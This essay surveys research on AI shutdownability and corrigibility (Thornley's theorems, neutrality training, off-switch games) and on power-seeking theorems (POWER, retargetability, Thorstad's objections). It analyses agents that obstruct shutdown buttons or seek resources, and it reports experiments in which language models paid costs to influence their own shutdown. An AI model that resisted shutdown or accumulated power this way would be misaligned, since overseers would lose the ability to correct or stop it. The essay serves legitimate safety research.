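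An agent could escape by having no preference between the two outcomes, but the Second Theorem limits how often it can do so. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer when the length is the same. The theorem shows that such an agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one.

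To see how the proof works for one pair, suppose the agent has no preference between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2. *Completeness* requires that, of any two options, the agent rate at least one as no worse than the other. If it prefers neither, it must be indifferent, rating them exactly equal. It prefers a short run with 4 facts to a short run with 3, so by transitivity it must also prefer the short run with 4 facts to the long run with 2, which means one extra fact is enough to create a preference about when to shut down.

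The Third Theorem addresses the hope that an agent won't interfere with the shutdown button because doing so would mean giving up too much. Suppose the agent prefers finding 6, 2 and 5 facts on three successive days to finding 6 and 2 and then shutting down. Suppose it is also patient enough to give up one fact on the first day for three more on the third, so it prefers 5, 2 and 8 to 6, 2 and 5. By transitivity, it prefers 5, 2 and 8 to finding 6 and 2 and then shutting down, so it will sacrifice a fact on the first day to avoid shutdown on the third. More patient agents will sacrifice more, but patience also helps make an agent useful.

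Thornley then asked which of the conditions a useful agent could break, and chose completeness. Without it, "no preference" need not mean "exactly equal". A person may have no preference between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician, and a slightly better salary in law might not change that. Similarly, an agent can have no preference between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, and still have none when the short run offers 4, so the step from no preference to a new preference is no longer valid.

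In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs, or "trajectories", of the same length. He proves that such agents, given some further conditions, satisfy a principle he calls Neutrality+. A neutral agent compares two options by adding up how well each does at every possible length, ignoring how likely each length is.

Suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, which gives a 90% chance of a short run worth 2 and a 10% chance of a long run worth 4. It can also obstruct the button, which reverses the chances and lowers each value by 1. Ordinary expected utility is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8 for obstructing and 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 for leaving the button alone, so it favours obstructing. The neutral agent compares the unweighted sums, 2 + 4 = 6 for leaving the button alone and 1 + 3 = 4 for obstructing, so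 it leaves the button alone. The principle covers only options that leave the same set of lengths possible, so it doesn't directly rule out an action that makes early shutdown impossible.

Critics doubted that an agent with such preferences would act sensibly. If it prefers A+ to A and has no preference between either of them and B, it might swap A+ for B and then B for A, and end up worse off. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that gaps of this kind lead agents to play strategies that are worse whatever happens. Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, denies this and offers theorems in support. The agent could avoid the loss by remembering that it gave up A+ and refusing the second swap. But an agent that keeps choosing this way may come to act as if its preferences were complete, an effect that a commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* calls "trammelling".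 If that happened to preferences about shutdown, the Second Theorem would apply again.

### Training small agents to be neutral

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues introduced a reward function that reduces an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. They tested it on simple agents in a single gridworld, a small board of cells where the agent moves around and collects coins. Cullen, Garland and colleagues tested it on neural networks and a language model in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), using boards and prompts that were not part of the training.

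In Thornley and colleagues' example board, the agent shuts down after two moves unless it steps on a button that gives it one more. It can reach a coin worth 2 without the button and a coin worth 4 with it. The agent's score in each round is the value of the coins it collected divided by the most it could have collected at the length it chose, so the best short run and the best long run both score 1. Its reward is this score multiplied by a factor that depends on earlier rounds. With the settings used, the factor in the second round is about 0.95 if the agent repeats its first choice of length and 1.05 if it switches. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing each length half the time. Thornley and colleagues had proved that the best policies under this reward are exactly neutral between lengths and collect as much as possible at each length.

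| | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with the PPO algorithm | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Network trained with the A2C algorithm | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

Neutrality here is how random the choice of length is, measured in bits, with a maximum of 1 for two lengths. A score of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21, and 0.96 to about 62 to 38. The networks were also 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) more useful than networks trained simply to collect coins. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the networks from overfitting to the training boards. The language model only had to pick one of five courses of action from a written description.

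"Useful" has also acquired a technical meaning. An agent that always takes the short run and collects the coin worth 2 gets the maximum usefulness score, although the other coin is worth twice as much. Cullen and colleagues admit that scoring agents by the value of the coins they collect would be closer to the ordinary sense, but this would reward an agent for always pressing the button, and they want to remove that preference.

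A later version of the work tests behaviour closer to the original worry by letting language models pay a cost to influence when they shut down. Cullen and colleagues report that, after training, the average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from 0.59 to 0.01 for Qwen and from 0.53 to 0 for Llama. That is a large improvement, but an agent that satisfied Neutrality+ would never pay, so the theorem doesn't yet describe these models.

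### What the human doesn't know

In the original off-switch game, a perfectly rational human was enough to make deferring the AI's best choice, but that human also knew everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption, so the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, though they still share the same payoff.

Suppose an action is worth X + Y. Only the AI sees X, which is 5 or −1, and only the human sees Y, which is 2 or −2, with all four combinations equally likely. If X is 5, the action is worth 7 or 3, so the AI should act without waiting for the human. If X is −1, the action is worth 1 or −3, so the AI should wait and let the human decide. This is the best joint plan, and it is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 2.75 on average. If the AI always waits, a human who sees −2 can't tell whether the action is worth 3 or −3,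 and the average falls to 2. So even with a perfectly rational human and a perfectly well-meaning AI, the AI ignores the off switch half the time under the best plan.

In this example, the AI loses nothing by always waiting if the human is told X, but the paper finds that in other games, giving either side more information can make the AI defer less.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a value in its own right, instead of hoping that it will follow from a shared goal. The agent has five values in strict order:

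1. defer to the human
2. preserve the human's access to the switch
3. tell the truth
4. keep its impact on the world low
5. do its task

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower value makes up for a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable game. He then extends the guarantee to many steps and to agents that create other agents, and bounds the probability of a violation when the agent has learned its values with some error. In the example above, an agent with this ordering always waits. By waiting, it loses 0.75 if it can't tell the human about X, and nothing if it can.

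Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent that somebody has tampered with will ever violate corrigibility. For example, an agent might run some program and disable its off switch when the program finishes. Predicting what this agent will do means predicting whether the program ever finishes, and Turing proved that no method can do this for every program. It is possible, however, to check whether an agent violates corrigibility within a fixed number of steps.

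*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of assistance games, the family that includes the off-switch game. It combines incomplete preferences with utilities in which one value outweighs any amount of another.

### One concept or several?

One reason to treat corrigibility as a single concept is that nearly all of this work starts from the 2015 paper. Holtman extends its list of requirements, Carey and Everitt check their definition against that list point by point, and Thornley says which parts he leaves out. Max Harms's proposal to make corrigibility an AI system's only goal also depends on corrigibility being a single concept, though Harms later doubted the proposal.

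The argument for several concepts of corrigibility is that the definitions disagree about particular systems. The manipulative chatbot is shutdown aligned but not shutdown instructable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires only that agents not prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. It drops the requirement that agents not cause these requests, because an agent about to do something catastrophic perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down. Thornley's definition excludes an agent that does this.

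| | Leaves the human's decision alone | Keeps shutdown working | Agents it builds also stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtman | If interfering costs something | Yes | Assumed |
| Carey and Everitt | Only as regards shutdown | Yes | Yes |
| Thornley | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| *Revisiting the shutdown problem* | May encourage shutdown | Not required | Not required |
| Nayebi | Through truthfulness | Yes | Yes |

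The second case is stronger, and splitting the concept has mostly been a gain. The off-switch papers had been less careful with the term, but Carey and Everitt, and separately Thornley, gave their properties new names instead of redefining "corrigible", much as analysts kept pointwise convergence when they added uniform convergence.

The origins of these definitions fit Lakatos's pattern better than those of the 2015–2018 definitions. Holtman had to add his sixth condition after a simulation produced a counterexample, and the case of the indispensable system forced Carey and Everitt to require caution. Thornley's theorems led him to incomplete preferences, but not through lemma-incorporation. Lemma-incorporation rescues a theorem, whereas Thornley wanted his theorems to stop applying, so he looked for a condition that an agent could violate. This changed the kind of agent he proposed to build,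 but not what he meant by "shutdownable". The change in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* came from a judgement about what people should want, not from a failed proof.

Caution is needed because the guarantee of benefit fails without it. Incomplete preferences are needed only if the other conditions of the Second Theorem have to stay. Thornley himself notes that Armstrong's utility indifference avoids the theorem by violating a different condition, that preferences don't depend on which other options are available.

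Researchers still rarely reuse one another's definitions. Thornley co-authored both sets of experiments on neutral agents. However, the 2025 paper on assistance games uses incomplete preferences independently, and Nayebi's proof builds on another group's game.

The subject test gives the least comfortable result. Thornley's definition directly addresses an operator's question of whether a system will shut down, and Carey and Everitt's also covers whether the system left the operator fit to decide. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that the technical fixes greatly reduce performance, and the gridworld results can't settle whether they do, because they measure usefulness separately for each length of run. Most of the definitions also cover only switching a system off. Holtman's button changes what the factory makes and leaves it running, which is closer to the correction operators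 usually want.

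## Defining power for the power-seeking theorems, 2008–2021

Work on corrigibility assumed that an agent with a goal usually has a reason to resist shutdown. Other researchers tried to prove how common that reason is. They started with an informal prediction about almost all goals, and had to define "power" and "almost all" before they could prove anything.

### Basic drives and instrumental convergence

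In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would by default have incentives to protect themselves, preserve their goals and gather resources. For example, a system might always do whatever it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. It would expect fewer paperclips if it stopped working or somebody changed its goal, and more if it had extra energy and machinery. This reasoning doesn't depend on paperclips, so Omohundro expected the same behaviour from systems with other goals.

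The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis in 2012 and called it *instrumental convergence*. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else. Bostrom held that attaining certain instrumental goals raises an agent's chances of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates the claim that these goals are useful from the claim that agents will pursue them. An agent may never pursue something that would be useful to it, so proving that a goal is useful doesn't prove that agents will pursue it.

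Waser replied to Omohundro in 2008 that cooperation and trade are useful for many goals too, so intelligent systems would tend towards ethical behaviour. In 2019 the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate. Omohundro's argument doesn't rely on instinct, but it was too imprecise for either side to show where the other went wrong.

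### Stripping regions for resources

In November 2015, MIRI announced an early attempt to make the argument exact, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016). The paper models a universe with a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Its resources determine which actions are open to it, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. "Resources" can mean energy or matter, but also technology, since a machine makes new actions possible. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and chooses the strategy with the highest total value.

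An agent is *indifferent* to a region if the region's state does not affect that total. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that returns every resource it borrows and yields something extra, as a solar panel eventually returns the energy used to make it.

Suppose an agent cares only about the number of paperclips in region A. With its existing resources, it can make at most 100. If it also strips region B of energy, it can make 150. Stripping B is a "cheap lunch", meaning that it returns at least the resources it uses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that when the agent is indifferent to B, every optimal strategy takes resources from it. This remains true if the agent cares about B a little. If the best and worst states of B differ by 30 in the agent's utility, stripping B still leaves the agent at least 20 better off. If they differ by 60, the theorem doesn't apply, because the loss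 in B could outweigh the gain of 50 in A. They also prove a weaker result for a cheap lunch the agent doesn't need. At least one optimal strategy takes it, so we can't rule out that the agent will.

They use the model to answer the critics. The agent will trade with the people in region B, as Waser expected, but only while trade brings in more resources than taking theirs would. Critics also point out that space holds far more energy than the Earth, but an agent that can strip both will do so unless stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields.

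The agent can be dangerous in the region where people live even if it cares about that region. In a toy version, regions consist of bits, and the agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1. It can burn a bit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. If it doesn't care about a region, it burns essentially all of it, provided enough zeros remain to flip elsewhere. If it does care, it sets some of the bits to 1 and burns most of the rest. Either way, the region ends up in a state that the people living there did not choose.

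Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their theorems are not difficult, and that people who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find them trivial. Much of the conclusion is built into the model, which assumes that extra resources never close off an action and that the agent knows the effect of everything it does. The proof can still change minds. The *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’* reports that its writer was surprised anyone had proved the thesis even in a toy model, and slightly raised their estimate of the risk from unfriendly AI.

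The model can represent self-preservation only crudely, by adding states after which the agent's actions have no effect. It also does not formalize Bostrom's "wide range of final goals". The theorem covers any utility function that meets its conditions, but does not establish how many do.

### The definition of POWER

Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, came to the problem after designing a penalty that discourages an AI system from changing its ability to achieve a range of randomly generated goals. In tests, an agent with this penalty went around a box instead of pushing it irreversibly into a corner, although nobody had specified that boxes mattered. Turner said on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that he had not known why preserving the ability to pursue random goals should also preserve the ability to pursue the right one. He began the work on power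 to find out what in the structure of the world links the two abilities.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, understand power as the ability to achieve goals in general. Their measure, written POWER, applies to a state s in a Markov decision process:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random, V(s) is the return that the best policy for R collects from s, and E is the average over the draws. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change its current reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted sum into an average per step, so an agent that receives 0.6 on every later step scores 0.6 whatever the discount.

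Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a hall with three doors. Each door leads to a room the agent can never leave, and shutdown is also permanent. Every state has a reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. After shutdown, the agent receives one random reward forever, so the POWER of shutdown is the average of that reward, 1/2. From the hall, the agent goes to the room with the highest reward. The largest of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1), so the POWER of the hall is 3/4.

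The definition also gives sensible answers when the layout changes. If the agent must first walk along a corridor to reach the hall, it has less control over the near future, and with γ = 0.9 the POWER of the corridor is 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.725.

POWER came from comparing candidate measures on small examples, not from a failed proof. *Empowerment*, an existing measure, scores a state by how much information an agent's actions carry about what it will observe n steps later. In one environment in the paper, the score depends on whether n is even or odd. In two other environments, a pair of states always have the same score, although only one lets the agent control an intermediate state and the final state independently. POWER gives the intuitive answer in each case.

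### Most rearrangements of a reward function

The hall's higher POWER doesn't by itself show that agents will go there. Showing that requires a theorem about how often going there is the best policy, with "how often" defined without guessing which goals people will give to machines. The 2021 version, retitled *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, defines it by counting rearrangements.

Suppose the reward is 0.9 for shutdown and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 for the three rooms. The best policy for a farsighted agent, one with γ close to 1, is to shut down. The hall's reward hardly matters over a long future because the agent collects it only once. The four numbers can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. In 6 of them shutdown has the 0.9, and in the other 18 a room has it, so the best policy is to go on. These counts are the same for any four distinct rewards.

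Turner and colleagues call a claim true of *most* reward functions if, whichever one we start from, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the claim as go against it. Ties count for neither side. They state this for probability distributions over reward functions, which includes the case where the designers know the reward exactly. The proof that most rearrangements favour going on takes four steps:

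1. Find a way of relabelling the states that turns what the agent can do after shutdown into something it can do if it goes on. In the example, it is enough to swap shutdown with the first room. "Stay in shutdown" becomes "stay in the first room", and the other two rooms are unaffected.
2. Take any assignment of rewards for which shutdown is best, such as the one above, and swap the rewards in the same way. Now the first room has 0.9 and shutdown has 0.7, so going on is best.
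3. Swapping again restores the original assignment, so no two assignments can have the same partner.
4. Every assignment that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours going on. The assignments that favour shutdown can't be in the majority.

Swapping shutdown with the second or third room gives each assignment two more partners, so the ratio is 18 to 6. The definition of "most" requires only at least half. Later theorems on retargetability build on the same kind of argument.

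The proof assumes nothing about the agent except that its policy is optimal, but it does require the environment to include a copy of shutdown among the ways of continuing. Suppose that the only alternative to shutdown is to walk back and forth between two rooms forever. If the three rewards are 1, 0 and 0, walking is better in two of the three rearrangements, because one of the rooms then has the 1. If they are 1, 1 and 0, shutdown is better in two of the three, because the walker spends half its time in the room worth 0. Walking covers twice as many states as shutdown, yet neither choice is best for most rearrangements of every reward function, so counting states is not enough.

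The general theorem replaces rooms with the share of time an agent spends in each state in the long run, so it also covers loops and chance events. If one set of these long-run patterns contains a relabelled copy of another set, and neither overlaps with the remaining patterns, then for most reward functions the best long-run policy is at least as likely to end in the larger set. So farsighted optimal policies tend to avoid any particular final state, such as shutdown, as long as the agent could stay for good in another state.

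A companion result doesn't require the agent to be farsighted. Suppose the agent can take one corridor to a single room or another to three rooms. The routes match step for step, so at any discount rate the corridor to three rooms is at least as likely to be the better choice for most reward functions.

### From the 2019 drafts to the 2021 theorem

The formula for POWER hardly changed between 2019 and 2021, but the theorems about it changed several times, as did the claims that Turner and his co-authors based on them.

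In an early draft, written before Smith and the others became co-authors, Turner divided the POWER of a state among the routes leading out of it. Each route's share counted only the reward functions for which that route is best. In the example above, the start state has POWER 4/5 for a farsighted agent, because the agent can reach four final states. The hall contributes 3/4 of this, or 0.6, and shutdown the remaining 0.2. Turner proved that if one route contributes enough more POWER than another, it is more likely to be best. For uniformly drawn rewards, a route that contributes 100 times as much is at least 50 times as likely to be best.

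A route's share already depends on how often the route is best. The hall contributes three times as much as shutdown because it is best three times as often, whereas the hall's own POWER is only 1.5 times that of shutdown. So the theorem was close to the tautology that agents tend to take the routes they tend to take. The draft nevertheless drew the very strong conclusion that the farsighted optimal policies of most reinforcement learning agents in the real world are "malign".

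The co-authored version counts final states instead. If one set of final states is more than K times as large as another, a farsighted optimal policy is more than K times as likely to end in it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a grid from a standard AI textbook, letting the agent stay in any of its 11 squares. If one square stands for shutdown, 10/11 of reward functions have optimal policies that avoid it, even when avoiding it takes complicated preparations. Counting final states removes the circularity, though that may not have been the reason for the change.

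#### Tailored rewards

The 2019 theorem assumes that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues admitted that they could prove little of interest without this assumption, because someone could choose a distribution that makes any given action look instrumentally convergent. For example, shutdown would look instrumentally convergent under a distribution that always gives it the highest reward. Lakatos would have called excluding such cases by assumption "exception-barring".

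The 2021 version again allows the tailored distributions, but considers each one together with all of its rearrangements. If a distribution always gives shutdown the highest reward, other rearrangements of it always give one of the rooms the highest reward, and the theorem compares how many rearrangements there are of each kind. The old assumption, that every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, becomes a special case. Rearranging such a distribution changes nothing, so a claim about most rearrangements becomes an ordinary claim about probability.

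This change came from the proof, which required only that the rewards of two states could be swapped without leaving the class of reward functions under discussion. Identical distributions are just one way to guarantee that. No counterexample had refuted the 2019 theorem, so the closest parallel in analysis is how Jordan arrived at bounded variation.

The theorem became more general but weaker. The 2019 version gave a probability, such as 10/11, while the 2021 version gives a count of rearrangements, and designers don't choose among rearrangements at random. Thorstad objects to this, among other things.

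#### Detours

Optimal policies don't always lead to the state with the most POWER. The early draft mentions this, and an appendix to the 2021 version proves it with a small environment. In it, the action leading to a state with POWER 3/4 is optimal for only a third of reward functions, while the action leading to a state with POWER 2/3 is optimal for the other two thirds.

A traveller's choice between an inn and a port gives the same figures. From home, she can go to the inn or straight to the port. At the inn she can stay for good or continue to the port, and from the port she can go to either of two islands and stay there. She can end up in three places from the inn and two from the port, so if she is farsighted, the inn's POWER is 3/4 and the port's is 2/3. But she should go to the inn only if she prefers it to both islands, because it is a detour on the way to either of them.

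This is a global counterexample to the simplest version of the claim, that optimal agents move to whichever state has the most POWER. The theorem is unaffected because it compares sets of final destinations. Two of the three destinations are islands, and most reward functions favour going to an island.

An intermediate version blurred the difference. It called an action "robustly instrumental" if it helps with many goals, a term meant to improve on Bostrom's because nothing in his thesis literally converges. It also said that taking actions that allow strictly more control over the future is "always robustly instrumental". A reader named Ofer objected on an online forum with an example in which the first state has the most POWER, but for most reward functions the best policy is to leave it at once, even when γ is close to 1.

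Turner answered that he knew of such cases and that the sentence was poorly worded. He and his co-authors were about to publish a much broader version, whose abstract claims only that certain symmetries in the environment are sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power. The symmetry condition states what the swapping argument uses and doesn't just exclude Ofer's example, so adding it is a fair case of lemma-incorporation. The objection itself seems at most to have hastened the clearer wording. Ofer still found it hard to tell from the formal definitions, in plain terms, which environments the theorem covers.

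The conclusion became more modest too. The early draft had called optimal policies malign. The later version warns that learned policies are rarely optimal, that agents often see only part of their environment, and that the results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. No theorem forced this revision. The work had assumed optimal policies from the beginning, and the authors became more careful about what followed from that assumption.

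### Lottery tickets and action logs

Two other cases cast doubt on the definition of POWER itself. In the first, which comes from the paper, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so POWER counts the jackpot as within a player's reach, although we wouldn't normally say that an ordinary player has the power to win.

Turner and colleagues describe an environment with an astronomical number of actions. Half of them lead left, to a state from which the agent can easily reach two final states. The other half lead right, to a state where nearly every action leads to the same final state and only two actions lead elsewhere, each to a different final state. With uniformly distributed rewards, the right state has a POWER of 3/4 and the left state 2/3. But an agent that hasn't found the two rare actions is better off on the left, where it can still choose between two outcomes.

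To handle the lottery ticket case, an appendix to the paper defines a second measure, which replaces the best policy with the best one the agent knows. At the start state, this measure is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that knows how to reach three of the final states, and 5/6 for one that knows how to reach all five. The paper acknowledges that the original measure gets the lottery ticket wrong, rather than barring the case as a monster, but the main theorems still use that measure. Adding a second concept leaves the theorems intact but narrows what they are about.

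Ofer raised the more troubling case, in which the state includes a log of every action the agent has taken. After shutdown the agent can still press buttons that do nothing, but "shut down, then pressed left" and "shut down, then pressed right" are now different states, each with its own random reward. If the same number of actions is always available, every state has an identical tree of possible futures. All states then have the same POWER, and shutdown is no worse than anything else.

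Turner agreed with the calculation and that instrumental convergence disappears for most reward functions over such states. He replied that the goals people give to machines are not random preferences about action logs, so he still expected convergence in practice. He also thought the log was unnatural because, unlike a security camera, it keeps recording after someone has blown the agent up. Ofer answered that the agent might only be shut in a box, where it could still move without affecting anything outside. He argued that a log is a tiny part of the world and shouldn't make so much difference.

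Ofer seems right about the measure, and Turner is probably right about the goals, since people do care more about whether a machine is running than about which dead buttons it has pressed. But neither POWER nor the symmetry theorem contains that fact about people's goals. A modeller adds it by deciding which situations count as the same state, just as the choice of γ decided whether the cleaning robot should leave its dock. Turner's answer leaves the theorem unchanged and excludes the log by appealing to what goals are normally like, which makes it the nearest thing to monster-barring in the paper's history.

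## Retargetability and the critics of the theorems, 2021–2026

The 2021 theorem covers only agents that follow the best possible policy for their reward function. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* treated optimal policies as a reasonable formal stand-in for "highly intelligent agents" and left it to later work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn. When Turner revisited the proof to make this extension, he found that it hardly used optimality.

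### What the proof used

The proof pairs up assignments of rewards by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the rooms. This step only requires the agent's decision to change when the rewards do, so it also works for an agent that always picks the worst outcome. That agent would shut down if shutdown had the lowest reward, and after the swap it would go to the room that now had the lowest reward.

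Turner and Tadepalli (2022) built a new theorem on this observation in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their first example comes from the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player's character. If he goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he survives and gets either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. For each of five kinds of agent, the table shows how many of the six possible orders make death more likely than fruit, and how many make fruit more likely.

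| How the agent picks an outcome | Death more likely | Fruit more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| The lowest utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| At random from those worth at least 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| At random from all three | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Always death | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last agent prefers death in most cases, because nothing anyone does to the utilities changes its choice.

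The other four share a property that Turner and Tadepalli call *retargetability*. A decision procedure takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and gives the probability that the agent ends up in a given set of outcomes. Let A contain only death, and let B contain the cherry and the apple. The procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. For the agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry does this.

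Simple retargetability guarantees that, among the rearrangements of any parameter, at least as many favour B as favour A. A stronger definition gives a ratio. A procedure is retargetable n times over if, for every parameter, there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

- each permutation turns every rearrangement that favours A into one that favours B
- every result is a parameter that the procedure can take
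- different permutations never give the same result, even from different starting points

The theorem is that at least n times as many rearrangements then favour B as favour A. Each rearrangement that favours A has n partners that favour B, and no two rearrangements that favour A share a partner. In the Pac-Man example, we can swap death with the cherry or with the apple, so n is 2. This matches the 4 and 2 in the first row of the table. The 2021 paper had raised the question of whether several swaps guarantee a ratio.

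The parameter doesn't have to be a utility function. Turner and Tadepalli also describe an agent that reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with each of the other numbers gives five ways to retarget this agent.

They prove that a procedure is retargetable if its choices depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes and the larger set contains relabelled copies of the smaller one. This covers agents that usually choose the better outcome but make mistakes, and agents that draw a few plans at random and take the best. It also covers two designs suggested as milder alternatives to maximising. A *satisficer* accepts anything above a threshold, and a *quantilizer*, in its simplest form, picks at random from the best few per cent of plans.

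A system that only imitates people falls outside the theorem, because nobody can redirect it by rearranging a utility function. The theorem also doesn't cover acting at random. A Pac-Man who moves at random, for example, will probably die early. Acting at random differs from picking an outcome at random, and Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination.

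### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's longer example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer collects keys, swords and other treasure in a temple full of traps. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare.

The explorer starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If each first action has its own reward and the agent takes the best one, at least four times as many rearrangements of the rewards favour another action as favour the ladder. The same ratio holds for an agent that learns the rewards by trial and error. But if the explorer will die unless it climbs down, and the rewards depend on where it ends up, most rearrangements favour the ladder. The theorem therefore supports opposite predictions about the same action, depending on whether the modeller attaches rewards to actions or to outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli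 regard retargetability over actions as less concerning and less useful in practice.

They next consider an agent rewarded for what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because the score, the items held and the surroundings can all vary. If there were a thousand times as many, the rearrangements that make a reward-maximising agent leave the room would outnumber those that make it stay by at least a thousand to one.

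Real learning algorithms don't search all possible screens, so they may not be retargetable in this way. DQN, from 2015, never leaves the first room, so rewarding items in other rooms can't draw it out. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can find a sword as well as the key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli reason that if it stays for the key, it must value the key above the sword, so swapping the two values sends it out for the sword. Go-Explore, which solved the game, can explore far more of it.

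They speculate that better learning algorithms are generally more retargetable, so the tendency to keep options open would grow with capability. On this view, reinforcement learning agents weren't dangerous in 2022 because they couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. The argument about the game is only partly formal, and its proofs run to several pages, so applying the theorem to a realistic system would take a lot of work.

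### A proof-generated concept

Retargetability is the clearest case so far of what Lakatos called a proof-generated concept, although Turner and Tadepalli don't mention him. Each of the three conditions in the definition serves one purpose in the proof, and the definition has little other motivation. Jordan arrived at bounded variation in much the same way, also without responding to a counterexample. Turner reconsidered the 2021 theorem because real agents are not optimal, which makes the theorem hard to apply but not false.

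The definition of retargetability is so close to what the proof needs that the theorem follows almost at once. The difficult part is showing that a particular system is retargetable. Carathéodory's definition of measurable sets similarly moves the work to checking that particular sets satisfy it, but analysts can do this for the sets they care about. Nobody has yet shown that a large trained AI system is retargetable.

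The theorem also makes no reference to power. A and B can be any sets of outcomes, and the proof doesn't use POWER, the measure that the 2021 paper defined. Turner and Tadepalli connect the theorem to power by pointing out that an agent usually has to stay alive to reach the larger set, and that staying alive keeps more options open.

### Turner's reassessment

In September 2021 Turner told AXRP that maximising an objective seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from advanced AI. He later became more critical of how his own papers had used the word "reward".

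A network trained by reward may not aim at reward. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

Turner's change of view shows in how he introduced the new theorem. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), warns that real agents will not be "perfectly optimal". The conference version warns that trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal". The thesis wording suggests an agent that tries to maximise reward and falls short, while the later wording also fits an agent that isn't trying to maximise reward.

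Turner has since written that the 2021 paper badly mistakes reward for the trained agent's target, and that its sequel makes the same mistake to a lesser degree. He added disclaimers to the earlier paper. He still finds the theory beautiful and is proud of the 2021 paper, but he considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He hesitated to publicise the sequel because he thought the usual worries about utility maximisation were subtly misguided and feared that his result would reinforce them. He does think the result is informative about agents that choose plans by their consequences, such as how many diamonds a plan produces.

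This criticism affects what the theorems are about. If the parameter is an agent's actual goal, the swapping argument works as before. If it is the reward that designers use in training, the argument also requires that swapping rewards produce a matching change in the trained agent. Turner and Tadepalli only speculate that it would, comparing the swap to changing a person's reward circuitry and so their priorities.

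### Thorstad's objections

In his 2024 paper, David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, raises five objections to using the mathematics in the argument that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. He doesn't dispute the mathematics itself.

The most important of Thorstad's objections is *premise shifting*. The argument needs the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would be catastrophic for humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad finds money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The theorems show at most that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. He places this at a later stage of the argument, where it would explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent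 would try. Turner and colleagues filled the gap with a conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

The word "power" makes the gap easy to miss. An agent has power in the theorems' sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, which could be to help humanity or save the whales. Thorstad points out that an agent could even seek power by shutting itself down, if it valued shutdown most.

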